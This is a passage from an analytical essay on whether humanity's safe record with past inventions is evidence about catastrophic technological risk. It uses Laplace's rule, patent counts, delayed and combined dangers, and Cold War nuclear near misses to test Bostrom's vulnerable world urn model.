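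Harling found by experiment that the size of the unit hardly mattered, but he did not show why. Changing the unit multiplies *n* and *m* by the same number, so their ratio, *r* = *m*/*n*, stays the same. For large counts, the risk is *r*/(1 + *r*). The unit matters only when the counts are small enough for the 1 in Laplace's formula to affect the result. With the clock that starts in 1750, the risk is 22 percent if one counts in centuries, 28.5 percent in years and 28.6 percent in seconds.

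The risk under Laplace's rule therefore depends on how much inventing the next century will contain compared with everything before it, so nobody has to know how many inventions there have been. The GDP clock gives a high risk because it puts nine and a half times as many draws in the next hundred years as in the whole period since 1750.

The ratio explains why the clocks give different estimates, but the overall level of risk depends on the prior. The table's last column assumes 1,000 past draws and uses the prior from the previous section that gives 10 percent to a clean urn and spreads the rest log-uniformly. These assumptions lower every estimate by a factor of six or more. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends the simpler correction of replacing the rule's 50 percent risk for the first period with something more reasonable. If the risk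 in the first year after 1750 was 1 in 300, for example, the estimate for the next century falls from 28.5 to 15 percent.

Harling warns against taking his model too literally. One commenter objected that nobody would be around to observe an extinction. Harling concludes only that if far more technological progress lies ahead than behind, the lack of harm so far can't by itself make anyone very confident about the future.

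#### Percentage increases as draws

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson used a similar method to forecast another unprecedented event, the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Nobody had built it by the end of 2020. Counting calendar years since 1956, Laplace's rule gave a 20 percent chance that somebody would by 2036. With a first-year probability of 1 in 300, the figure fell to 4 percent. It was 8 percent when he counted researchers' work instead of years, and 15 percent when he counted computing power.

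Davidson's clocks differ by a factor of about four, and Harling's by a factor of ninety. One reason is that Davidson defined a trial as a percentage increase in the total research or computing so far. He did this because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would take.

The same approach would greatly lower Harling's GDP estimate. If one draw is a doubling of cumulative output since 1750, then on Harling's figures there will be 3.4 draws in the next century. If output in the first year was about a trillion dollars, there have been about 12 draws so far, and Laplace's rule gives a risk of 21 percent instead of 90 percent.

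But under this clock, a billion dollars of output carries less risk the more output there has already been. That is hard to reconcile with random draws, in which a later ball is as likely to be black as an earlier one. Uncertainty about the order of magnitude seems to belong in the prior. The log-uniform prior already has much the same effect, because it makes the risk depend on how many times the total doubles.

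### Faster invention

When people invent faster, a fixed period contains more draws, so the risk over that period rises even if no single draw becomes more dangerous. Suppose one ball in 10,000 is black. A century with 1,000 draws then carries a 9.5 percent risk, and a century with 5,000 draws carries a 39 percent risk. Spreading the 5,000 draws over five centuries would give the same total risk.

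Economists have studied this in models of growth. Jones (2010), in *Life and Growth*, describes a "Russian roulette" theory in which nearly all new ideas raise consumption, but each has a tiny chance of causing massive loss of life. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider the case where each experiment carries its own risk, regardless of how many others are under way. In that case, speeding up the whole sequence would bring any catastrophe forward without changing its probability. Stopping before the dangerous experiments would lower that probability.

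The number of future draws is also partly a choice. In Jones's model, as people get richer, they value extra consumption less relative to staying alive. Under many standard assumptions, the best policy is to slow growth for safety, in some cases to zero. Harling assumes 2 percent growth for a century, which may therefore be too high if people come to see invention as dangerous.

Calendar time matters more for the dangers of technologies that already exist. A nuclear war could start in a year with no new inventions, so the total risk depends on how long people live with the weapons. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that faster development can lower this kind of risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. Counting only new draws omits both the risk from existing technologies and the ways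 faster development can reduce it.

### Inventions that could have been black

Most inventions could never have destroyed a civilization. If everyone was certain beforehand that the zipper was harmless, its safety was equally probable under every hypothesis about the urn. Its safety is therefore not evidence for any of them, and counting the zipper as a safe draw inflates *n*.

Suppose only 50 of 1,000 past inventions had any real chance of being black. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 6 percent for the share of such inventions that are black, compared with 0.3 percent if all 1,000 count. The higher limit matters a great deal to someone worried about a particular threatening invention, but it doesn't change the forecast for inventions in general if the eligible proportion stays the same, because 6 percent of one-twentieth is still 0.3 percent. If 200 of the next 1,000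 inventions were eligible, however, Laplace's rule would give an 80 percent risk of at least one black invention, instead of 50 percent.

Choosing when to start counting raises the same problem. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting when the event first became much more likely. The Gherkin, a London office building, could not collapse before it was finished in 2003, so earlier years are no evidence that it is sturdy. Likewise, if nobody in the first millennia of farming could have made anything capable of destroying civilization, most of the draws in a count that starts with farming provide no evidence about the risk.

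When no starting date stands out, the post suggests averaging over several. A simple average of the results for farming and for 1750 is about 15 percent. The post also suggests the option of weighting the dates by how probable each makes the record. Under Laplace's prior, ten thousand safe years are about 40 times more probable if the danger began in 1750 than if it began with farming. This weighting raises the average to about 28 percent, almost the same as the result for 1750 alone.

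Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to count eligible draws directly to get a starting estimate of the chance that AGI would cause human extinction. He went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story about how they might risk an extinction-like catastrophe. His result was 0.61 percent per invention, which under Jeffreys' prior corresponds to 81 threatening inventions, none of which caused extinction.

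He also tried a second definition. He estimated what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used it to estimate how many past technologies he would have found threatening. This gave a risk of 6.3 percent, which corresponds to only about seven inventions. His two definitions therefore gave 81 and about seven eligible draws from the same list. Freitas-Groff says the definition of a threatening invention is subjective. He also thinks his estimates should perhaps be read as upper bounds, because they ignore other evidence, such as how long humans have already survived.

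### Variants of the same invention

Many eligible inventions are versions of one another. If the first rifle did not destroy civilization, a slightly more accurate rifle probably won't either, so its safety adds little evidence. Suppose inventions come in clusters of *c*, and all the inventions in a cluster share a color. The first draw from each cluster then reveals the color of the rest, so *n* safe draws count as only about *n*/*c* independent ones. With clusters of ten, 1,000 safe draws count as 100, and the rule of three's upper limit rises from 0.3 to 3 percent. If variants usually but not always share a color, the effective number of draws is between *n*/*c* and *n*.

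Freitas-Groff also grouped his 81 inventions into fairly distinct categories. He gives a 5 percent risk for a new category, which corresponds to nine categories, so *c* is about nine. The safe record is therefore much weaker evidence about a new kind of threatening technology than about another version of an old kind.

Clustering affects the risk over a century less than one might expect, because dividing both past and future draws by *c* leaves their ratio unchanged. Freitas-Groff's numbers allow a rough check. His main estimates concern extinction within fifty years of an invention, but he also gives estimates for ten years, which correspond to about 92 inventions in ten categories. The inventions counted only in the ten-year estimates are presumably between ten and fifty years old. If so, about 11 threatening inventions and one new category appeared in those forty years. At that pace,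 27 or 28 more inventions, or two and a half more categories, would appear in the next century. Laplace's rule then gives a risk of about 23 percent using the inventions and 19 percent using the categories.

These counts are so small that one extra category would noticeably change the result. But they show that the estimated risk per draw can vary eightfold while the risk over a century hardly changes. Clustering would affect the forecast more if the ratio of new kinds of invention to variants of old ones changed over time, and patent records suggest that it has.

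### Counting patents and technologies

In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues studied American patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners use about 161,000 codes, grouped into 474 classes, to record which technologies make an invention new. When the patent office introduces a code, it also reclassifies the older patents that the code fits, so the categories are consistent over two centuries.

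More than half of these patents date from after 1980. If patenting continued at its average pace from 1980 to 2010, the next century would bring about 1.7 times as many patents as the whole period from 1790 to 2010. If the total kept doubling every thirty years, the next century would bring about nine times as many. Under Laplace's rule, these ratios give risks of about 62 and 90 percent, close to Harling's results for person-years and GDP.

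About 40 percent of patents reuse an earlier combination of codes. Youn and colleagues found that this proportion stayed almost constant for the whole period, so leaving these patents out as variants would not change the forecast.

Counting the codes themselves gives a different answer. About 150,000 had appeared by the late nineteenth century, and only about 11,000 have been added since. If the next century adds another 11,000, the ratio of future to past draws is 0.07 and the risk is about 6 percent.

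| What counts as a draw | Ratio *m*/*n* | Risk, Laplace's rule | Risk, log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology codes, recent pace | 0.07 | 6% | 0.4% |
| Threatening inventions (Freitas-Groff) | 0.3 | 23% | 1.7% |
| US patents, constant pace | 1.7 | 62% | 6.3% |
| US patents, doubling every 30 years | 9.1 | 90% | 15% |

The same archive can therefore support a risk of 6 or 90 percent, depending on whether a ball is a new technology or a new invention that may combine old ones. Bostrom's easy-nukes story is a reason to prefer counting inventions. In it, glass, metal and batteries were all familiar and harmless, and only a particular arrangement of them was dangerous, so a count of new technologies could miss that black ball.

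A simple count of patents probably exaggerates how much new ground inventors are covering. Youn and colleagues call a combination narrow if all its codes come from one class. Among patents with several codes, the narrow share fell to about 30 percent after the Second World War and has risen since about 1970 to roughly half, so the boom in patenting came with a shift toward closely related technologies. If narrow combinations are more often variants, recent patents add less to the record than earlier ones, and future patents may add less risk. Narrowness is only a rough guide to importance, though. The patent for recombinant DNA, one of the founding techniques of genetic engineering, had 24 codes, 20 of them from a single class.

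Patents are also an awkward unit for counting draws from the urn. Nobody can patent a whole jet engine, but its many components can each have a patent. Patent records include ornamental designs, which can't destroy civilization, and leave out the ideologies and most of the scientific ideas that Bostrom counts as possible black balls.

#### Models of recombination

Inventors can keep finding new combinations without many new components because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of components. Ten components can form 1,023 combinations of one or more, and twenty can form more than a million. The biologist Stuart Kauffman built a theory of innovation around the "adjacent possible", the new things that could arise next from what already exists. *Biocosmology* (2022) describes an equation based on this idea. It adds up all possible combinations of existing things,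 giving less weight to larger combinations because they are presumably harder to find and test. The total becomes infinite in a finite time.

*Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) applies the idea of combinatorial innovation to the history of tools. It suggests that stone blades improved over hundreds of thousands of years, but that by about 5,000 years ago people had perhaps thousands of tools, from needles and pots to war chariots. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) finds that the total number of American patents grew faster than exponentially, as one would expect from a combination-driven model.

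A model in which the total number of draws reaches infinity on a particular date gives no usable forecast if taken literally. The ratio of future to past draws becomes infinite, and Laplace's rule makes disaster certain in any century that includes that date. For example, a simple hyperbolic curve through a total that doubled between 1980 and 2010 reaches infinity in 2040. People can make only a finite number of inventions, so growth has to slow before then.

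These models are more useful for thinking about the size of the urn. Youn and colleagues found that inventors had used only a small part of the possible combinations, and that the gap between the number possible and the number used was growing. Each new component adds many balls to the urn, but only the combinations people make count as draws. Under Broad's prior, the chance that the urn holds no black balls falls if the urn grows proportionally faster than the number of draws.

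The GDP clock could also understate how quickly people are drawing. Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that an economy can grow exponentially while the number of ideas it draws on grows combinatorially, which is much faster. But most of those ideas would not improve on existing ones, and it is unclear whether an idea that nobody adopts should count as a draw.

### Which clock to use

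All four of Harling's clocks would keep running if people stopped inventing. Even with no growth, a century of output at the level his figures imply for today would be about three times everything produced since 1750, so the GDP clock would give a 75 percent risk of drawing a black ball in a century with no draws. GDP reflects the acceleration of the last few centuries, but it seems a poor way to count new inventions because it mostly measures people reusing old ones.

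The farming clock is the easiest to reject. It counts a year in 8000 BC the same as a year today, so it places half of all draws before people had perhaps a few thousand tools. Starting in 1750 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because most patents are recent. Counting person-years is somewhat better because it allows for population growth, but it assumes that an average person invents as much now as in 1750.

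In principle, the best unit is a new kind of invention that people could reasonably have feared, since other draws provide little evidence about black balls. Freitas-Groff's categories come closest, but their counts are the least reliable because they depend on one person's judgment and the pace of new categories is estimated from a single case. Patents are much better documented, but nobody has sorted them by whether they could have been dangerous.

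No clock is clearly good enough to use alone. Without the farming clock, the ratio of future to past draws could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 10. If every tenfold range within those limits is equally likely, the average risk over the next century is 50 percent with Laplace's prior and about 6 percent with the log-uniform one. A better count of inventions could narrow the range, but it would not help us choose a prior.

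## Whether the past draws were really safe

Every calculation so far assumes that the balls already drawn were safe and will stay safe. Bostrom mentions several cases that come close to being black balls, though he does not count cases where an invention merely transformed a civilization.

Neanderthals and Denisovans, two archaic human populations, died out, probably in part because *Homo sapiens* had better technology. Like the peoples ruined by European ships, they had not invented what harmed them, so they don't count against the safe record. This exclusion will matter less in the future, because most people now belong to one connected civilization, and almost any invention that ruins it will be one it made itself.

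Two other cases are harder to exclude. Bostrom cites the geographer Jared Diamond, who writes that the people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse. Bostrom says their practices may have at least partly caused the collapses, but he describes the two groups as cultures or local populations, not civilizations.

If these two collapses count as black draws among 1,000 past inventions, Laplace's rule gives an 87.5 percent chance of at least one more in the next thousand, instead of 50 percent. The simplest form of the vulnerable world hypothesis would also be confirmed, because the urn would have held black balls. But a count that includes these collapses should also include all the small societies that cut down trees and survived, so 1,000 inventions is the wrong total. Both collapses were also far below Bostrom's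 threshold for devastation.

Bostrom finds clearer examples of long-delayed harm in other species, if evolutionary adaptations count as inventions. A species may do well by adapting to a narrow niche, lose the traits it would need elsewhere, and eventually die out.

### Delayed color

Technologies can also take a long time to do their damage. Bostrom imagines a worse version of global warming, in which greenhouse gases build up with little visible effect until temperatures suddenly jump. Before the jump, people would count burning fossil fuels as a safe draw.

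Recent draws are incomplete observations because a black technology may not cause its disaster immediately. Suppose the delay is random and averages 50 years, with the same chance of disaster in each year. The probability that the disaster has happened by age *a* is then 1 − exp(−*a*/50). At 20 years this is 0.33, so about two out of three black technologies would still look safe. When black balls are rare, a 20-year-old technology that has caused no disaster counts as about a third of a safe draw. If the delay were always exactly 50 years, the absence of a disaster after 20 years would be no evidence that the technology is safe.

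| Age of the technology | Worth in safe draws, random delay averaging 50 years | Worth in safe draws, fixed delay of 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.18 | 0 |
| 20 years | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50 years | 0.63 | 1 |
| 100 years | 0.86 | 1 |

Because invention has sped up, much of the record is recent. If the total number of inventions has always doubled every thirty years, as American patents did between 1980 and 2010, half of all inventions are less than thirty years old. A thousand draws then provide only as much evidence as about 460 draws with the random delay, or 315 with the fixed one. The rule of three's upper limit on the share of black balls rises from 0.3 percent to about 0.65 percent with the random delay and 0.95 percent with the fixed one.

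A delay also means that one of the balls already drawn could be black, a risk that would remain even if all inventing stopped today. With the random delay, Laplace's uniform prior gives a 54 percent chance of this. The log-uniform prior, with 10 percent reserved for a clean urn, gives about 5 percent.

These figures are too pessimistic for the urn as a whole, because they assume that every black ball is slow. People would soon recognize a bomb that anyone could make as a black ball. Slow harm also leaves time to respond. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of industrial chemicals, were damaging the ozone layer until governments phased them out under the Montreal Protocol. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and Bostrom imagines a history in which industry used far more of them, with dramatic but delayed effects on the climate. A delay helps only if people notice the harm before it is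 too late to stop.

### Conditional color

A ball can also change color because of what people draw after it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that a technology's destructive power depends on other technologies and on its whole environment. Fire is much less dangerous where there are fire-retardant materials, firefighters and fire laws. Whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already make antibodies against it. Nielsen therefore thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis is about whole collections of technologies, which he calls "technia", rather than single inventions.

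Nuclear weapons are a real example. Nielsen retells an interview in which Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, said that building a crude bomb would be very simple for someone who already had the plutonium. But plutonium is hard to make, and a treaty controls its distribution. If someone invented a cheap way to make it, a decades-old design would become far more dangerous. The same could happen without any new invention if the treaty broke down.

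Nielsen also describes an imaginary planet where no one can see the danger until it is too late. Its air is carbon dioxide, which normally puts out fires, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. Then their chemists learn to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, and the magnesium ignites. It burns so hot that it breaks down the carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the sands. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If the idea works, the inhabitants could have a long and flawless safety record that contains almost no evidence about fire, because no earlier invention had brought the oxygen and the spark together.

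If the danger comes from combining technologies, the number of past draws is a poor measure of how much people have tested. A thousand technologies form 499,500 pairs, and a second thousand would add about 1.5 million more. Suppose every pair is equally likely to be black and people try each pair as soon as both technologies exist. Laplace's rule then gives a 75 percent risk for the next thousand technologies, instead of the 50 percent it gives when technologies are counted singly. If the danger comes from groups of three, the risk is 87.5 percent. In practice, judging by the patent records, people try only some of the possible pairs.

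Later inventions can also make earlier ones safer, as firefighting did for fire. Conditional color is therefore a reason to be less certain about the past draws, but not necessarily more pessimistic.

### The fragile world hypothesis

A civilization might also collapse without drawing any black ball. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that an accumulation of white and gray balls could be enough, because technologies come to depend on one another. If a system needs all of its *N* components, and component *i* fails with probability *Fᵢ*, the chance that the system fails is

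1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ)

where the product runs over all *N* components. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a given year, a system with ten components has a 1 percent chance of failing that year, and a system with a thousand has a 63 percent chance.

Manheim compares old and new farms. A family farm once needed little more than the family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and it could often borrow from its neighbors if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, specialized computer chips and remote servers, and a failure in any of these can affect many farms at once. Companies often don't know what they depend on. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami had shut down.

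Manheim's hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He says this assumes that at least one critical system, such as agriculture, keeps trading resilience for efficiency. It also assumes that resources never become so abundant that resilience is easy to maintain, and that some weaknesses remain hard to find. For all of civilization to collapse, there must also be no simpler system to go back to, and failures must either spread or share a common cause.

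A further condition is that failures are rare enough for people to build systems too complex to repair or replace before anything goes wrong. Manheim argues that moderate spending on safety can make failures this rare, because it prevents the small ones that would have exposed a problem early. A long period without failures could then be part of how the danger grows.

An invented example shows how little such a period would prove. Suppose the risk of collapse is now 1 percent a year and has always doubled every thirty years. Civilization then had a 65 percent chance of surviving until today, but if the doubling continues, it has a 98 percent chance of collapsing within the next century. A perfectly robust civilization would have been certain to survive until today. Survival therefore favors robustness by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, even though the two hypotheses give very different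 forecasts.

The record does not refute the hypothesis, but that is not a reason to believe it. Manheim supports it mostly with examples and economic reasoning, and he thinks the risk is probably not yet critical. The carmakers' trouble with pigment shows that hidden dependencies exist, but it did not set off a wider collapse. He also acknowledges that computer networks are not fragile in this way, because engineers designed them to tolerate faults. It seems plausible that fragility adds to the risk, but much less clear that it makes collapse inevitable.

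### What gray balls add to a count of zero

Sorting every draw into black or not black discards most of what people know about gray balls. In Razzaghi's mouse example, the harm at higher doses was a better guide to the risk at the lowest dose than the zero observed there. The harm done by past inventions could be informative in the same way.

Suppose that 16 of 1,000 inventions had each led to more than a million deaths, and four of those to more than ten million. If the number kept falling by a factor of four for each tenfold increase in deaths, about one invention in 4,000 would kill more than a billion people. Suppose instead that no invention had killed more than a thousand people. Neither history contains a black ball, but the first is far more worrying. The numbers are made up, and a real pattern might not continue beyond the harms already seen. Still, anyone estimating the black share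 would want to know which history is closer to the truth.

Near misses are also informative. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but a coin that teeters on its edge before falling, as in a near miss, is more worrying than one that falls flat at once.

Hellman's example from engineering is the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal accidents before July 2000. That month a tire burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Burst tires had ruptured Concorde fuel tanks before, but a count of fatal crashes would not have included those incidents. Concorde tires failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than 10 percent of the failures pierced a fuel tank.

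#### Estimating the chance of a nuclear war

In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) used near misses to estimate how likely a nuclear war had been during the Cold War. He started with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and one in two, while his national security advisor, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in a hundred. Lundgren averaged the middle of Kennedy's range, 41.7 percent, with Bundy's figure to get a prior of about 21 percent.

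He then assumed that war would have required a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that half of such provocations would have led to nuclear war. No such provocation took place, which lowered his estimate for the crisis to 11.5 percent. He treated all the other Cold War crises as equal to one more Cuban crisis and arrived at 14.3 percent for all of them together.

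Lundgren estimated the risk of war by mistake separately. He listed accidents and false alarms, and gave more weight to those that leaders were more likely to mistake for an attack. He counted only one as an actual mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence that it was one. The estimated risk of war from mishaps over the whole Cold War is 34.9 percent with this incident in the model and 14.6 percent without it. A method that counted only nuclear wars would give the same estimate with or without the incident.

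Together, the crises and mishaps give a 44.3 percent risk of nuclear war. Lundgren also calculated a higher figure, 60.9 percent, which includes the danger of a large conventional war and allows for the possibility of more crises and false alarms than actually occurred. Bostrom cites Lundgren as putting the chance of avoiding nuclear war below 50 percent, which is true only of the higher figure. Both figures depend heavily on judgment. The lower one ranged from 7.3 to 91.2 percent when Lundgren halved or doubled all seven of its main assumptions.

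Bostrom notes that other scholars, including the prominent international security writers Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability of nuclear war has always been very low. Optimists can also read the near misses as some evidence that deterrence and safeguards work, since each crisis ended peacefully.

Finding more near misses would not settle the dispute. The yearly risk is the frequency of near misses multiplied by the chance that one of them ends in war. After *k* near misses in *T* years and no war, the frequency is *k*/*T*, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(*k* + 2) that the next one ends in war. With ten near misses in 66 years, the yearly risk is 1.3 percent. With forty, it is 1.4 percent. Counting only the 66 safe years gives 1.5 percent. The results are close because each additional near miss raises the estimated frequency but lowers the estimated chance that the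 next one ends in war, and the two effects nearly cancel.

Near misses therefore add little without separate evidence of how easily one could have turned into a war. For the Cuban crisis, this evidence is largely the opinions of the people involved. Kennedy's estimate of the risk was more than thirty times Bundy's, and Hellman (2022) quotes another of Kennedy's advisers, Douglas Dillon, as seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* objects that there is no way to decide between such subjective estimates. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, questions the validity of the published estimates because they rest on intuition or very simple analyses. He adds that perhaps the most serious incident of the Cuban crisis became public only in 2002, so the list of near misses is incomplete.

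Hellman suggests looking for better evidence in war games that ended badly and in cases where non-nuclear deterrence failed. He estimates the risk to be on the order of 1 percent a year.

Even Lundgren's higher figure would not make nuclear weapons a black ball, because Bostrom's hypothesis requires devastation to be extremely likely, and some nuclear wars would fall short of his threshold. But if nuclear weapons carried even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, it is hard to defend a simple count of safe draws, which gives them the same weight as oral rehydration solution.

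### Whether the safe record was luck

Bostrom explains the absence of black balls by saying "We have just been lucky." In the usual sense of the word, avoiding a disaster is lucky only if the disaster was likely. Someone who crosses a field unharmed was lucky if it was full of mines, but we can't tell from the safe crossing alone whether it was.

A safe record is evidence against luck, because surviving counts against any hypothesis that made survival improbable. A run of 1,000 safe draws had less than an even chance only if more than about 0.07 percent of the balls are black. Under the log-uniform prior, the probability that the share is this high falls from 32 percent before any draws to 2.4 percent after 1,000 safe ones. Under Laplace's prior, it falls from almost 100 percent to 50 percent.

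In a related objection, Ćirković says in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that luck is notoriously hard to prove in science. He also doubts that drawing balls from an urn is more than a very crude model of real technology. He would rather map possible technologies in advance than treat invention as random.

Bostrom may mean only that care and wisdom do not explain the safe record. This could be true even if the urn held no black balls, because people would then have needed no wisdom to survive. The point is a fair criticism of complacency, but it doesn't show that anything dangerous was ever close.

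To support the stronger claim, Bostrom needs counterfactual evidence that a small change in circumstances would have led to disaster. Some of this evidence concerns individual decisions. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that such decisions, often made in disobedience of protocol, have prevented nuclear use on several occasions. If most officers in Petrov's position would have reported an attack, it was lucky that he was on duty. The degree of luck depends on what his superiors would have done next, and Lundgren's initial guess was a 40 percent chance of war. Such evidence can make a reasonable case that we were lucky with nuclear weapons, but it can't be extended to the many inventions that never came close to causing a catastrophe.

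Bostrom's other counterfactual evidence concerns nature. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom thinks we may regard it as lucky that scientists got this calculation wrong rather than the one about the atmosphere.

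The atmosphere was never going to ignite, whatever anyone calculated. If luck was involved, it was that physicists relied on a calculation that could have been wrong but turned out to be right. How lucky they were depends on how often experts get such calculations wrong, and two cases are far too few to estimate that.

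## Inventions do not come out in random order

Even if every past draw was really safe, the record is a good guide to later inventions only if they resemble the earlier ones. The calculations for random draws were based on that assumption, because in them the order of the colors carries no information. Probability theorists call such draws exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same results is equally probable. If an outside observer regards ten draws as exchangeable, a single black ball among them is as likely to come first as last.

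In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that anyone who regards an endless sequence of draws as exchangeable has to reason as if the urn had a fixed but unknown share of black balls and each draw came from it independently. Laplace's rule is this kind of reasoning with a uniform prior on that share.

Draws can be exchangeable even if the contents of the urn change. George Pólya studied an urn where each ball drawn is put back with another of the same color. Suppose it starts with one white ball and one black. The chance of drawing white and then black is 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6, and the chance of drawing black and then white is also 1/6, so the order doesn't matter. After *n* white draws, the urn holds *n* + 1 white balls and one black, and the chance that the next ball is white is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), as in Laplace's rule.

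Inventions have an order, since nobody could have built a jet engine before people learned to work metal. This order makes the safe record misleading only if it is related to how dangerous the inventions are. Suppose the color of every possible invention were a matter of pure chance, unrelated to what the invention does or depends on. The colors would then come out in random order even though the inventions would not, and early draws would be a fair sample of later ones.

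Later inventions are very probably more dangerous than earlier ones. A person with a flint axe can kill only a few people, while some later inventions affect the whole planet. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) cites a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that new technologies act over larger and larger areas. This leaves the world more exposed to their misuse in any one country.

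### Tubes, elastic bands and many hands

Bostrom accepts that the plain urn is too simple and suggests several changes to make the metaphor more realistic. The urn is presumably "highly tubular", because people have to remove some balls before they can reach others. Elastic bands connect some balls, so pulling one out drags others along. A crowd of prospectors hoping for gold, glory and citations replaces the single careful hand. Each of these changes also affects what the safe record can show.

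In a tubular urn, all the draws so far have come from the top. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) gives online video as an example of something that was out of reach when internet connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. If each layer of the tube had its own share of black balls, unrelated to the others, 1,000 safe draws from the top layer would put an upper limit of 0.3 percent on that layer's share and would be no evidence about the next layer. More plausibly, neighboring layers are similar, so the record is better evidence about the next few inventions than about those a century away, even if few draws come in between.

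Elastic bands are one reason variants of the same invention count for less than independent draws. They can also connect balls of different colors. The discovery of fission, for example, led to both power stations and bombs. In a passage Clancy quotes, von Neumann says useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". A black ball could therefore come out attached to an invention everybody wanted.

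When many people draw from the urn, one person's caution does little to keep a ball in it. If 100 laboratories each have an independent 2 percent chance of pursuing a discovery that looks dangerous, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. This makes the future more worrying, but it also makes the safe record slightly better evidence about what the urn contains. A crowd is less likely than a single cautious inventor to have produced that record just by leaving every suspicious ball alone.

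### An urn that refills itself

The number of balls within reach can also grow as people draw. Tria and colleagues built a model of this, the urn with triggering, from Stuart Kauffman's idea of the adjacent possible. In their urn a color identifies a particular thing, such as a song or an invention, and has nothing to do with danger. The rules are:

1. The urn starts with a number of balls, each in a different color.
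2. Somebody draws a ball at random, writes down its color and puts it back with ρ extra copies. Familiar things thus become more likely to come up again.
3. If the color has never come up before, they also add ν + 1 balls in brand-new colors, which represent the possibilities that the novelty has opened up.
4. They go back to step 2.

Suppose the urn starts with ten untried colors and ν is 2. Each novelty uses up one untried color and adds three, so the number of untried colors grows by two each time, and people never come close to running out. After 1,000 novelties, 2,010 colors are still untried, and after 10,000 novelties, 20,010 are.

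That undermines one of the few ways the safe record could show that there are no black balls. Broad's formula for the chance that an urn of *N* balls is entirely safe after *n* safe draws, (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1), approaches 100 percent as people empty an urn with fixed contents. If each color here stands for one possible invention, the formula gives 1,001/3,011 after 1,000 novelties and 10,001/30,011 after 10,000, about 33 percent both times. The chance would stay near a third however long the safe record became, even if danger had nothing to do with the order of the draws.

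If ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colors drawn grows in proportion to the number of draws raised to the power ν/ρ. With ν = 2 and ρ = 4, a hundred times as many draws produce only ten times as many different colors. Tria and colleagues found this kind of slowdown in all four of their data sets, which recorded words in texts, songs people played online, edits to Wikipedia pages and tags people attached to web content. If inventing works the same way, a clock that measures all economic activity will overstate the number of new draws.

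The same study in effect tested exchangeability. The researchers grouped songs by songwriter and Wikipedia pages by the page that had first linked to them, then compared the real sequences with randomly shuffled ones. Shuffling would have made no difference if the order had carried no information, but related novelties came in bursts in the real sequences. To reproduce the bursts, the researchers added a rule under which the next draw favors balls related to the last one, much like Bostrom's elastic bands. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes an older urn by Hoppe in which new colors also appear, but one novelty does not help bring about another.

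These data are about songs and web pages, and Tria and colleagues only speculate that the model applies to technology. Nothing in the model makes later balls more dangerous than earlier ones. But it does show how a black ball could be missing from the urn, and so impossible to draw in any number of tries, until a particular harmless invention put it there.

### A danger that starts later

A small example shows how much the order of draws can matter. Three hypotheses each have a prior probability of one-third. On the clean hypothesis, the urn has no black balls. On the steady hypothesis, every draw has a 1 percent chance of being black. On the delayed hypothesis, the first 1,000 draws are safe and each later one has a 1 percent chance of being black. People have made 500 draws, all safe.

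| Hypothesis | Chance of 500 safe draws | Posterior | Chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 49.8% | 0 |
| Steady | 0.7% | 0.3% | Almost 100% |
| Delayed | 100% | 49.8% | 99.3% |

The safe draws have almost ruled out the steady hypothesis, but they can't distinguish between the other two, because both imply that every draw so far would be safe. Averaged over all three hypotheses, the chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 draws is about 50 percent. Without the delayed hypothesis, it would be 0.7 percent.

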